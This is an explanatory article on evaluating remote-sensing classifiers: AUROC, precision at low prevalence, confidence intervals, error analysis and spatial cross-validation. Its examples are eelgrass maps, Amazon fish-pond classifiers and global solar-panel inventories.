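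AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of images without the target that the model flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with eelgrass a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

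If three eelgrass frames score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bare frames score 0.6 and 0.2, the eelgrass frame has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one eelgrass and one bare frame, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model no longer finds any eelgrass. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but the user may not have found it. In an early SeagrassFinder experiment on another transect, one network had an AUROC of 0.877 but an accuracy of only 73%.

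Neither number measures the amount of eelgrass, which an environmental impact assessment usually needs. Elsäßer and colleagues estimated cover as the share of frames with eelgrass in each ten-second stretch of video. As they acknowledge, a stretch with one thin shoot in every frame therefore gets the same 100% cover as a dense meadow.

SeagrassFinder had no expert cover estimates for the Copenhagen transects, so it compared its method with expert labels for 15 minutes of video from a site about 150 km away. The Spearman correlation was 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two methods rank the same stretches of video. The very small p-value is evidence only against a correlation of exactly zero, and it overstates that evidence because neighbouring stretches overlap. The expert labels were sparse and subjective, so the weak correlation does not prove that the method fails.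 The paper gives good evidence that its method can detect eelgrass, but very little that it can measure eelgrass cover.

### Precision where seagrass is rare

Precision falls as the target becomes rarer, as it did in the pond example, while AUROC, recall and the false positive rate need not change. Let π be the prevalence, in the sense of the share of all images that contain the target, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of all images, a share πR are correct detections and a share (1 − π)F are false alarms, so

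precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A model's precision can vary widely with how common eelgrass is. In the Copenhagen data, eelgrass was present in 53.5% of the labelled frames on the test transect but in only 2.6% on another. A model with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 91% on the test transect and 19% on the other.

The formula also helps check published scores. In *Feasibility to detect rapid change and disappearance of seagrass*, Yamakita, Igarashi and colleagues (2026) mapped vegetation on a tidal flat at Ako, Japan, from free Sentinel-2 satellite images with ten-metre pixels. Overall accuracy was 95.2%, recall 69.2%, precision 52.2% and specificity 96.6%, so F was 3.4%. Solving the formula for π gives about 5%. A map showing no seagrass would therefore have been about 95% accurate.

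Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of mapped area to true area, since both have the number of correct detections as their numerator. For Sentinel-2 the ratio is 1.33, so the map showed a third too much seagrass in the test. Images from GRUS, a commercial satellite constellation, gave worse results despite their finer resolution. Their recall was 57.5% and their precision was 19.6%, which implies a mapped area almost three times the true area, although their overall accuracy was 90%.

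These maps do not reliably show whether a particular spot has seagrass, but the Sentinel-2 series did detect a collapse. The mapped area fell from 13.2 hectares in May 2025 to 0.6 in October, a much larger drop than the usual seasonal decline. Field surveys found buried eelgrass stems but no living shoots. In the test, nearly half the pixels flagged as seagrass had been false alarms. If bare seabed had produced them at a steady rate, much of the mapped area should have remained after the plants died. It didn't, so the false alarms probably lay mostly at the edges of real vegetation and disappeared with it.

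### Depth, density and species

A single accuracy score for a seagrass map averages over places where the plants are easy to see and places where they are nearly invisible, and the most obvious difference between these places is depth. Braun, Dahl and colleagues (2025) built the map in *Distribution of coastal blue carbon habitats in Sweden* on a national satellite layer of underwater vegetation with an estimated accuracy of 72%. That estimate comes mainly from sheltered water less than six metres deep. Drone checks showed that only 30 to 65% of the vegetation was visible to the satellites, depending on the coast, and that the vegetation they missed was mostly deeper. The layer also omitted 21 of 225 seagrass meadows that authorities monitor on the west coast.

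Elsäßer and colleagues note that human impacts on seagrass usually show most clearly at its deepest limit. Errors there matter because a satellite map could stay the same while a meadow loses its lower edge.

Murky water hides shallow plants too. In Florida's Indian River Lagoon, *Improving Micro– and Macro–Algae Speciation Mapping for Management* found that the seagrass pattern from Sentinel-2 images closely matched field surveys but became inconsistent when the water was turbid. Sentinel-3 images, which have much coarser pixels, did not show the seagrass.

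Sparse seagrass meadows are harder to map than dense ones. *A Review of Remote Sensing Approaches for Monitoring Blue Carbon Ecosystems* (Pham, Xia and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of satellites in which high-resolution images gave an overall accuracy of 57% for classes of percentage cover. The best precision for the densest class, 70 to 100% cover, was 76%. Species maps reached an overall accuracy of 66%.

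The newer Ako maps do not separate species, and the collapse shows why this matters. The "seagrass" that remained after August 2025 was probably a smaller species, *Zostera japonica*, together with green algae. Those pixels may be right for someone interested in total vegetation, but nearly all of them are wrong for someone monitoring eelgrass, *Zostera marina*, whose true extent was close to zero.

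Conditions were much easier at the mouth of the Romaine River in Québec, where other plants were scarce and 49 to 60% of the field observations had eelgrass. Lemieux, Lalumière and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of pixel-oriented k-NN machine learning algorithm performance*, achieved over 90% accuracy there in each of four survey years, using half-metre images taken at low tide in the growing season. The accuracy and precision might not carry over to a coast where eelgrass is rare or mixed with algae.

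### How certain a test score is

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of images, and another draw of images would give a different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n independent images, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

EeLISA scored 96% on 247 scans, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. It scored 1.3 points lower than DeepLab, a gap smaller than that margin. But both networks labelled the same scans, so comparing their results scan by scan would be a more precise test.

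The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples or proportions near 0 or 1. It uses the same information but allows for the uncertainty in p itself, and it never goes below 0 or above 100%. Braun and colleagues compared their final map with 222 field sites and found it right at 194, or 87%, with a Wilson interval of 82 to 91%. Only 34 of those sites had submerged vegetation, and the map was right at 27 of the 34, or 79%, with an interval of 63 to 90%. The 79% is the figure that matters to someone interested in seagrass. The check was also lenient, since it counted the map as right if the correct habitat appeared anywhere within 30 metres.

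The uncertainty in F1 and recall depends more on the number of positive images than on the total. F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so adding a thousand easy images of bare sand does not reduce the uncertainty in F1. Suppose a test of 100 images includes ten with seagrass, and a model finds eight and raises two false alarms. Its F1 is 16/20, or 0.80, and the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 49 to 94%. If the model had missed one more seagrass image, F1 would be 0.74, and if it had found one more, 0.86. Accuracy would change by only one percentage point in either case.

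The interval around F1 has no equally simple formula, so researchers commonly use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculate F1. They do this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results. With ten positives, this interval will be wide too. Hogan and colleagues' F1 of 0.81 for ponds was based on 18 positive images.

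All of these intervals assume that the images are independent, which frames from one video are not. SeagrassFinder's 290-metre test transect supplied over 1,000 labelled frames, more than three per metre. The formula gives a margin of 1.8 points for SeagrassFinder's 90.2% accuracy, but if the frames contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the margin is nearly six points. Even the wider margin applies only to one strip of seabed on one day. The same type of model scored 86.7% when the team tested it on a different transect, though with less training data. A better approach is to test on many transects and bootstrap whole transects instead of frames.

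Nearby points cause a worse problem when some are in the training set and others are in the test set. *Satellite-derived bathymetry of Arabian Gulf ports under leakage-free validation* (2026) describes the same problem for water depth rather than seagrass. When every training point was at least 225 metres from the test points, errors were 1.1 to 1.25 metres, even with local training data. The same group had earlier reported an error of 0.29 metres on part of one survey. The paper argues that a random split mostly tests whether a model can fill the gaps between soundings 10 to 20 metres apart. A confidence interval would not reveal this problem, because the problem shifts the score itself.

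### Finding out why a model fails

A score says how often a model is wrong. Error analysis looks for the reasons, so that someone can do something about them. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of labelled images, including ones the model got right, and compare them with the reference.
2. Sort the errors by kind, such as missed plants, false alarms and badly drawn edges.
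3. Group all the images by condition, such as depth, water clarity, plant density, site and season, and calculate an error rate for each group.
4. Look at the images in the worst groups, and return to the site if necessary, to find the cause.
5. Decide whether to relabel, retrain or restrict the use of the model, and then test again on new images.

Images the model classified correctly are included because error counts alone can mislead. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 900 clear-water frames and 30 in 100 murky-water frames. Clear water has more errors, but its error rate is about 6%, compared with 30% in murky water. Error rates for small groups also need uncertainty intervals. If a team compares twenty conditions, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

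When the reference is wrong, it needs relabelling. *Estimation of Seaweed Biomass in Shallow Coastal Waters Using UAV Bathymetric LiDAR*, which surveyed seaweed with a laser on a drone, attributes some of its local disagreement with divers' measurements to errors in the recorded positions of the divers' sample squares. In the Copenhagen videos, the boat's recorded position was 5 to 20 metres from the camera. Someone who used those positions to test a satellite map with ten-metre pixels could wrongly blame the map for an error when the eelgrass was one or two pixels away.

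Retraining helps when the image contains the information but the model doesn't use it well. Water absorbs red light, which makes eelgrass harder to tell from brown and green algae in deeper footage. Elsäßer and colleagues used software to restore the colours before training and testing, and their best network's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 90.2%. But Yamakita and colleagues found that models trained on colour-corrected GRUS images did significantly worse, so they trained on the uncorrected ones.

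More training can't supply information that the image doesn't contain, so use of the classifier has to be restricted where that information is missing. The eelgrass team's two-millimetre limit is one such restriction. The Swedish vegetation layer would need another for deeper water, where the map label should be "not visible" instead of "no vegetation". Marking those areas as unknown would shrink the mapped area, but it would stop planners from treating an unseen meadow as bare seabed.

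## Whether a model works in a new place, with aquaculture ponds as the example

An error analysis covers only the conditions in its test images. If an agency moves a model from one Brazilian state to another, the forests, farms and weather change, and the error rates may change too. The Amazon basin, for example, covers more than seven million square kilometres, but almost 90% of the labelled fish farms in the main study of its fish ponds came from a single state.

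### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a model was trained on and those it later classifies. One form is a change in scenery. Ponds in another region may differ in shape, surrounding vegetation and water colour, which can both lower the model's recall and raise its false positive rate.

Sometimes only the class proportions change in a new place. If ponds look the same but are rarer, for example, precision falls. A user who knows the new proportions can calculate the new precision without labelling more images.

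A new sensor or season changes how the same pond looks. A sensor with coarser pixels blurs the narrow dyke between two ponds, and a pond drained for harvest is bare mud.

A new region may also contain classes that were missing from the training data. A model trained only to tell fish ponds from rivers and lakes may label a salt pan as a pond, with a high confidence score, because salt pans are also shallow, rectangular and man-made.

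These shifts usually arrive together, which makes it hard to say which one caused a drop in performance.

### From Rondônia to Amazonas

In 2023 Greenstreet and colleagues tested how well pond classifiers work in new places. They had 2,322 fish farms that staff at Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research corporation, had identified by hand, and 2,812 examples of other water bodies from a government dataset. The two kinds of example were unevenly distributed across states. Rondônia had more than twice as many fish farms as other water bodies, while Amazonas had nearly eight times as many other water bodies as fish farms. Only 7 of Rondônia's 52 municipalities had both.

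One model marks water pixels in free Sentinel satellite images and joins neighbouring ones into water bodies. A second model then classifies each water body as a fish pond or something else. The team trained the second model separately on three areas, each made up of one municipality or two close together, with only 300 to 400 labelled examples. They chose the settings on another municipality and tested the models on municipalities in Rondônia that had not been used for either step. They then tested the same models on Amazonas, where the climate, vegetation and level of development are different.

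They also varied the model's inputs. One version used only red, green and blue. Another used the median over time of each of 14 radar and optical bands. A third used seven percentiles of each band, from the 5th to the 95th, for a total of 98 layers. The percentiles show how much a pixel changes, so a pond drained for harvest has unusual values in its lowest or highest percentiles, unlike a lake with steady water.

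| Model | F1, Rondônia | Precision, Amazonas | Recall, Amazonas | F1, Amazonas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, hand-designed features | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Colour only | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Percentiles | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Percentiles, attention pooling | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Percentiles, masked input | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
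| Percentiles, masked pooling | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Percentiles, masked attention pooling | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The models' scores in Rondônia were almost no help in predicting how well they would work in Amazonas. All the neural networks scored between 0.91 and 0.95 in Rondônia, but between 0.44 and 0.89 in Amazonas. The percentile model was among the best in Rondônia but did worse than the simpler median model in Amazonas.

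The two F1 columns are not quite comparable because the test sets had different proportions of ponds. The reported scores imply that about two thirds of the test cases in Rondônia were ponds, while the team balanced the classes in Amazonas. With its Rondônia error rates, the percentile model would have scored about 0.92 on a balanced set, so nearly all of its fall to 0.69 comes from the move to Amazonas.

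In Amazonas, the percentile model missed 44% of the ponds and the colour-only model missed 69%. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest clouds as a possible cause, because cloudy pixels got into the high percentiles and the model often labelled those tiles as ponds. That can't be the main explanation, because tiles wrongly labelled as ponds would lower precision, and the percentile model's precision was 0.99. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed ponds, but choosing one requires labels from the new region.

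The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did worst. It used features from the most accurate earlier study, such as a water body's perimeter and compactness. Random forests using these features had reached accuracies above 95% in Asia, but the accuracy in Rondônia was 77%. This is probably partly because Asian fish farms are mostly blocks of geometric ponds, unlike many in the Amazon.

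But the Asian figures may also have been too high. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that the earlier studies all checked their maps against expert readings of high-resolution images, and several reported that people struggle to tell fish ponds from salt pans and rice paddies. A classifier that made the same mistakes as the experts would have scored too high, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 95% and 77% comes from moving to the Amazon.

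### Misleading background cues

A network trained on a few hundred examples can learn any feature that happens to separate the two classes, including the vegetation around the water. If most fish ponds in one municipality lie in pasture and most other water bodies lie in forest, pasture is a good predictor of fish ponds there but may be a bad one in the next state.

The team tried several ways to make the model focus on the water. The network turns each pixel into a list of 64 numbers, then averages the lists over the whole tile before classifying the tile, a step called pooling. Masked pooling averages only the lists for water pixels. Input masking goes further and sets every land pixel to zero before the network processes the tile. Attention pooling uses a weighted average whose weights the network learns, and masked attention pooling also fixes the weights on land at zero.

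Greenstreet and colleagues show example maps of the learned weights. In these examples, ordinary attention put heavy weight on the water but often put some on the surrounding land too. With the mask, the weights were close to uniform across the water. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the land rather than from finding especially informative parts of the pond.

A few example maps are weak evidence about what a network relies on. The scores are better evidence, because the two attention models differ only in the mask. F1 in Amazonas was 0.65 without the mask and 0.86 with it. Background cues don't fully explain the low score, though, because the median model also had no mask and scored 0.81.

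Some of the surroundings are also useful. *Mapping Brazilian aquaculture ponds using Remote Sensing* (São José, Novo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Embrapa specialists identified fish ponds for a national map. Besides rectangular shapes, they looked for sheds that might hold feed, unpaved access roads and turbulence from aerators. A shed is there because of the fish farm, so it may remain a good clue in another state. This could explain why masked pooling did better than masked input. Each water pixel's 64 numbers already contain some information about nearby land, so masked pooling keeps part of the context, while masked input removes all of it.

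Contrastive pretraining takes another route and uses images without labels. The team cut two pieces from the image of one water body and distorted each of them by rotating it, rescaling the bands, dropping a sensor or blanking out the land. It then trained a network to give the two pieces similar lists of numbers, and to give pieces of different water bodies different lists. For a piece i and its partner j, the quantity to minimise is

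loss = −log [ exp(s(i, j) / 0.07) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / 0.07) ]

Here s is the similarity of two lists, from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over every piece in the batch except i. Suppose the batch contains only i, its partner j and a third piece. If i's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to the third piece, the loss is about 0.003. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69, because the network's output doesn't distinguish the partner from the third piece. After this training, the team froze the network and fitted a simple classifier to its output using the few hundred labels.

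This model had the best F1 in Amazonas, 0.89, but Amazonas was not entirely new to it because the pretraining used unlabeled water bodies from both states. This advantage is fair in practice, since anyone mapping a new state has its satellite images, but it makes the comparison with the other models less direct. The team pretrained only one such network and found that results varied a lot with the choice of distortions, so the 0.89 is less certain than the small spread in the reported scores suggests.

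### The same classifier with the original class mix

The Amazonas scores depend on a balanced test set, which the team made by discarding most of the other water bodies. Before that step, the labelled data contained 284 ponds and 1,964 other water bodies.

With a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86, the masked attention model would find 244 of the 284 ponds and wrongly flag about 30 of 284 other water bodies, or 10.6%. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all 1,964 other water bodies, it would raise about 209 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 244 / (244 + 209), or about 0.54.

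The order of the models would change too, because when ponds are rare, a model with few false positives gains on one that finds more ponds. At the original mix, F1 would be about 0.70 for the plain percentile model and 0.66 for masked attention pooling, although the percentile model did much worse on the balanced set. The median model (0.78) would roughly tie with contrastive pretraining (0.76).

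These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for Amazonas, because the team kept the water bodies nearest to ponds rather than a random sample. The precision of 0.54 may be too low, if water bodies near ponds are harder to classify than remote forest lakes, or too high, if the remote ones include kinds of water that the model classifies badly. The ratio of 284 to 1,964 is also the ratio among water bodies that somebody had labelled, not among all those in the state.

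The scores also leave out ponds that the first step, the water detector, missed. On a separate set of individually mapped ponds, the detector found at least one water pixel in only 84%. If it did equally well in Amazonas and the contrastive model then recognised 85% of the detected ponds, the whole system would find about 71% of all ponds there.

### Why neighbouring test images flatter a model

If Greenstreet and colleagues had set aside a random fifth of all their labelled water bodies for testing, the scores would probably have been higher but less useful for judging whether the model works in a new place.

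Suppose a farm has ten ponds, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. The two test ponds have the same soil, water colour and surroundings as the other eight, and the satellite photographed all ten in the same second. A model can classify the test ponds correctly by recognising the farm. As with the water-depth soundings, the score then measures how well the model fills gaps within known farms, but the user wants to find farms that nobody has recorded.

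Geographers call this resemblance between nearby places spatial autocorrelation. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which ignoring it made results look up to 40 percent better. Researchers usually address this by keeping whole areas together when splitting the data, as Greenstreet and colleagues did with municipalities.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

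Many mapping projects have too few labels to set some aside permanently, so they use cross-validation. They divide the labelled data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Random cross-validation assigns the labels to parts at random. Spatial cross-validation makes each part a separate block of land, or leaves a gap between training and test points.

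Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued for spatial cross-validation in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. When they predicted forest biomass in central Africa, random cross-validation suggested that their model explained more than half of the variation, but spatial cross-validation suggested that it explained almost none. They concluded that many published maps could be much less accurate than their impressive scores suggest.

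A year later, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the remedy is wrong as well. The accuracy of a finished map is the share of its pixels with the right label, which can be estimated by checking a probability sample from the whole map. This requires no assumption about spatial autocorrelation, because the sample is drawn at random. In their tests on biomass maps, random cross-validation overstated accuracy when the labels were clustered, and the spatial methods they tried could understate it severely.

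Cross-validation can overstate or understate a map's accuracy, depending on how far the test tiles are from the training data. Suppose a pond map has 10,000 tiles, and the model is right on 95% of the 8,000 tiles near the labelled ponds and 70% of the 2,000 tiles far from them. The map is then 90% accurate. Random cross-validation tests the model only close to its training data and gives about 95%, which is 5 points too high. Spatial cross-validation with large gaps tests it only far away and gives about 70%, which is 20 points too low.

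The main reply to Wadoux and colleagues is that a probability sample is often unavailable. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, note that people often build these datasets "by merging all data available from different sources", which does not produce a random sample. Heuvelink, a critic of spatial cross-validation, acknowledged in a lecture that probability sampling is expensive and not always feasible, according to ISRIC, a soil information institute in the Netherlands. Without such a sample, Wadoux and colleagues would consider random cross-validation but still avoid spatial cross-validation. That advice is hard to accept for clustered labels because, in their own tests, random cross-validation was too optimistic for them.

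*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) argues that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues ask how accurate a given map is, while Ploton and colleagues, like Meyer and Pebesma, worry about models used in places without data. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), a simulation study, makes a similar distinction. It supports spatial cross-validation for judging models but says its findings probably do not apply to the accuracy of maps.

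Others have sought a compromise. In the made-up example, weighting the two results by the share of tiles gives the correct figure, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) proposes weights that depend on how densely people had sampled each area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a method that chooses the splits so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the map's pixels and the nearest label. The two sides now disagree less, and *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) calls for more methods that adapt the test to the area being mapped.

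No way of splitting the data can test conditions that none of the labels cover. If every label comes from one municipality, the 70% in the example is unknown. For such cases, Meyer and Pebesma propose marking a map's area of applicability, the part where conditions are similar enough to those in the training data for the cross-validated error to be believable.

The calculation measures the distance from each new pixel to the nearest training example, using the model's variables, such as rainfall or brightness, rather than kilometres. Important variables count for more. Dividing this distance by the average distance between training examples gives a dissimilarity index. The cut-off is the largest index, excluding outliers, found among the training examples when each is compared with examples in the other cross-validation folds. If the cut-off is 0.8, a pixel with an index of 0.5 is inside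 the area of applicability and one with an index of 3 is outside.

This would be a sensible warning for a pond map, since it could mark the parts of Amazonas that look nothing like Rondônia. But the index measures only whether the input resembles the training data, so a salt pan that looks like the training ponds in every band would fall inside the area of applicability even though the model would mislabel it as a pond.

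For someone who has a finished pond map and wants to know its accuracy, Wadoux and colleagues are right, and checking a random sample is worth the effort. Someone who must choose a model before mapping a new state has no map to sample yet, so testing models on held-out regions is more useful. The Amazonas test did this. It showed that some models transfer better to a new state than others, but it did not measure how accurate a map of Amazonas would be, because the labelled water bodies were not a random sample.

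### Recent checks on pond and sea-cage maps

In *Remote sensing and computer vision for marine aquaculture*, Quaade, Vallebueno and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect floating fish cages in Google Earth images of Mediterranean fish farms outside France. They then applied it to aerial photographs of the French coast, so both the place and the image source were new. On a held-back tenth of the French images, the detector had a precision of 91% and a recall of 73% for individual cages. The team had used the other French images to choose the confidence threshold and the rules for discarding isolated detections, so the detector was partly tuned to the new location.

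The team also looked for cages that the detector had missed. People checked all 11,630 images with any detection, all 6,846 images near known farms that had no detection, and a random 1% of the remaining 783,355. They found 37 cages in the images near known farms that had no detection and none in the random sample, and allowed for up to 275 more in the images nobody checked. Of the 4,010 cages they found, 99% were in images with at least one detection, however low its score. A reviewer who looks at every image with a detection would therefore miss far fewer cages than one would expect from the 73%.

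Image quality mattered more than the change of country, at least for the totals. Production estimated from the detected cages was 55% below official statistics for 2000 to 2004, when the photographs were poorer, but much closer in most later periods. The detector would also be unsuitable for a region that farms fish or shellfish in underwater structures.

*A Novel and Automated Approach to Detect Sea- and Land-Based Aquaculture Facilities* (2025) reports about 85% correct recognition of Italian fish farms. The test images included Tuscany, a convenient test area because it has all the types of farm the detector covers. The result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a region with other types.

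In the largest recent pond study, *Pond aquaculture dynamics in Asia* (2025), Ottinger, Liu and colleagues tracked 3.66 million ponds across coastal Asia. They started from a satellite map of ponds in 2019 and used older Landsat images to see which ponds already held water in each year back to the 1980s. They report that pond area grew from about 6,500 square kilometres in 1988 to over 19,000 in 2019.

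The reported accuracy of 83.1% is a recall, the share of ponds on the 2019 map that the Landsat method also found to hold water that year. The 2019 map was also made from satellite data, and it agreed with high-resolution images 91.9% of the time. Recall does not count land wrongly labelled as water, so a method that labelled all of Asia as water would score 100%.

The share ranged from 76.9% in China to 94.4% in Vietnam. Ottinger and colleagues found that the method missed small ponds more often, which makes sense because one Landsat pixel covers 900 square metres. They give average sizes of 340 square metres for missed ponds and 1,040 for detected ones. Those averages can't both be right for the full dataset, because its total area implies an average of more than 5,000 square metres per pond. Pond size doesn't explain the differences between countries, because Vietnam's ponds are much smaller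 on average than China's.

The trend is less certain than the 2019 map. Ponds that farmers abandoned before 2019 are not on that map, so the method can't count them in earlier years, and growth looks faster than it was. But a 2019 pond that was a flooded rice field in 1990 may count as a pond in both years, which makes growth look slower. Ottinger and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The test also covers only 2019, while the images from the 1980s are scarcer and come from older sensors. "More than threefold growth" is best read as describing the places that were ponds in 2019.

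Pacheco and colleagues report that their multimodal system has significantly higher precision and recall in the Amazon than random forests and supervised neural networks. But they validated it in Rondônia, where the older networks already did well. The 2026 paper *Large Multimodal Models Enable Scalable Monitoring of Aquaculture Ponds* also reports a consistent advantage over conventional networks. Repeating the Amazonas test would show whether the advantage holds in another state.

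Zindi's *GeoAI Aquaculture Pond Identification Challenge by FAO and ITU* (2026), a public competition run for two United Nations agencies, tested change over time instead. Entrants had to classify ten-metre patches of ground as pond or other land cover, with training data from one period and test data from another. The leaderboard score weighted F1 at 60% and AUROC at 40%, and the rules fixed the threshold at 0.5. This combination is well suited to a distribution shift because F1 changes when a model's scores generally drop, for example in a cloudy year, while AUROC does not.

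## What solar-panel inventories miss and what they wrongly include

Entrants in Zindi's pond competition labelled individual patches of ground. An inventory lists objects, such as all the solar farms in a country, usually with each one's outline, construction date and generating capacity. Turning labelled images into such a list takes several more steps, and each can add errors even if every label is right.

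### From labelled pixels to a list of sites

The first step is to group solar pixels into sites and combine detections of the same site from different images. Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues (2021), in *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units*, searched Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels and SPOT images with 1.5-metre pixels. If the overlap between two outlines exceeded 30% of the total area the two covered, the team kept the SPOT outline. Otherwise it joined them. Fujita, Ancona and colleagues (2023), in *Georectified polygon database of ground-mounted large-scale solar photovoltaic sites*, later tried to check their own list of US solar farms against this inventory, but gave up on comparing completeness because too many outlines covered two neighbouring sites or only part of one.

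The next steps are to date each site and estimate its capacity. *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) dates a site to the first quarterly satellite image in which its model marks at least 10% of the site's area as solar. To estimate capacity, it multiplies the area by a typical power density, which is 51.5 megawatts per square kilometre for sites built before 2019 and 65.9 for those built from 2022 on.

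Assigning a single date to a whole site can misstate its capacity when the site grows, even if the model finds every panel. Suppose a solar farm covers 0.2 square kilometres in 2018 and expands to 2 square kilometres in 2023. The method dates the whole site to 2018 and gives it a capacity of 103 megawatts. On the same assumptions about power density, the true figures are about 10 megawatts in 2018 and 129 in 2023. The inventory would therefore overstate the 2018 capacity tenfold and understate the 2023 capacity by a fifth.

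An inventory's completeness, or recall, is the share of real installations, or of their total capacity, that it includes. A false inclusion is an entry for an installation that doesn't exist, and a duplicate is a second entry for the same installation. Duplicates are a particular risk when an inventory combines several sources, as Michigan State University's *GM-SEUS 2025* (2026) does. It merges existing US datasets and fills their gaps with new image analysis.

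Boundary error is the difference between the outline in the inventory and the true one. Measuring it requires agreement on what the outline should contain. Kruitwagen and colleagues checked a small sample of the volunteer-drawn outlines they used for training. They found that 73% contained only the panels, 18% also included the gaps and equipment between them, and 9% followed the boundary of the whole site. Fujita and colleagues compared their outlines of the panels with outlines of all the land disturbed by construction. The disturbed area was about 25% larger at the median, so two people using different definitions can differ by that much without either making a mistake.

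### When a detection counts as a match

To calculate completeness, one has to match each inventory entry to a real installation. Two outlines usually count as a match if their overlap, measured by the Jaccard score from the eelgrass tests (also known as intersection over union), exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

The same threshold is much stricter for small objects. If an outline lies two metres too far east, a solar farm 100 metres square still has an overlap score of 0.96, but a rooftop array five metres wide and four metres deep scores only 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the rooftop detection fails to match and counts as both an omission and a false inclusion.

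For rooftops, matching detections to known installations by distance is often more practical. *OpenPVMapper* (Kasmi, 2026), a database of French rooftop systems, treats a known installation as found if a detection lies within 30 metres. This allows for small position errors, but on a dense street the detection may be of a neighbour's panels, which overstates completeness.

Object scores can be very different from pixel scores. On the test set from the 2021 inventory, Robinson and colleagues' method found 80% of the solar pixels but only 20% of the solar objects. Large sites contain most of the pixels, so a model can miss many small sites and still get a high pixel score. Some detected sites may also have counted as missed because their outlines were split or merged. The 20% is probably too pessimistic as an estimate of Global Renewables Watch's completeness, because the test set includes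 sites smaller than the 10,000 square metres it sets as its target minimum. But the 80% isn't a reliable guide to how many solar farms are missing either.

### How researchers checked the main inventories

DeepSolar, a 2018 project by Yu and colleagues, mapped panels across the continental United States. According to Kruitwagen and colleagues, it reached 93.7% precision and 90.5% recall for non-residential systems. Their own inventory extended the search to nearly half of the Earth's land and listed 68,661 sites as of 2018.

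Global Renewables Watch lists 86,410 solar sites as of mid-2024. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper* began with 63,616 sites in May 2024, and a later version has about 105,000, with an estimated capacity of 1,185 gigawatts.

For the US database, Fujita and colleagues started instead from a federal list of power plants, looked for each one in aerial images and drew its outline by hand. USGS's *United States Large-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Database (ver. 3.0, April 2025)* (2025) describes the same method. The current release, USGS's *United States Large-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Database (ver. 4.0, April 2026)* (2023), covers ground-mounted sites of at least one megawatt.

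| Inventory | Who reviewed the entries | What the team tested | Did anyone look for missed installations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kruitwagen and colleagues, world | Two people, every detection | 122 regions in 40 countries | Yes, people labelled every site in those regions |
| Robinson and colleagues, world | An automatic filter | The method on older test sets; the map on country totals | Only in the older test sets |
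| TransitionZero, world | People, using 10-metre images | About 2,000 random entries, in sharper images | Not in this test |
| Fujita and colleagues, United States | A second analyst, every outline | Five other solar datasets | Yes, against 1,082 volunteer-mapped sites |
| Kasmi, French rooftops | People, a small share of entries | 1,862 entries, chosen by source or size | Only through capacity totals |
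| Kasmi and colleagues, French rooftops | People, a sample in every department | 18,023 detections | Yes, with 13,847 known installations |

TransitionZero's sample is good evidence about false inclusions. About 1% of the 2,000 entries were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5%. TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper shines a brighter spotlight on solar growth* (2024) reports an error rate below 0.5% for a later release. Neither figure measures completeness, because an inventory could omit most solar farms and still have no false inclusions.

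Comparing Solar Asset Mapper with the 2021 inventory would not reveal many omissions, because TransitionZero imported validated outlines from that inventory. The comparison also would not reveal any site missing from both.

Robinson and colleagues compared their map with national capacity figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The squared correlation was 0.96, even though the map's total was 574.5 gigawatts too low, because correlation ignores scale. A map that contained exactly half of every country's capacity would have a squared correlation of 1. Part of the shortfall exists because IRENA's totals include small rooftop systems and the map does not. Country totals can't separate this rooftop capacity from the capacity of solar farms that the map should have included but missed.

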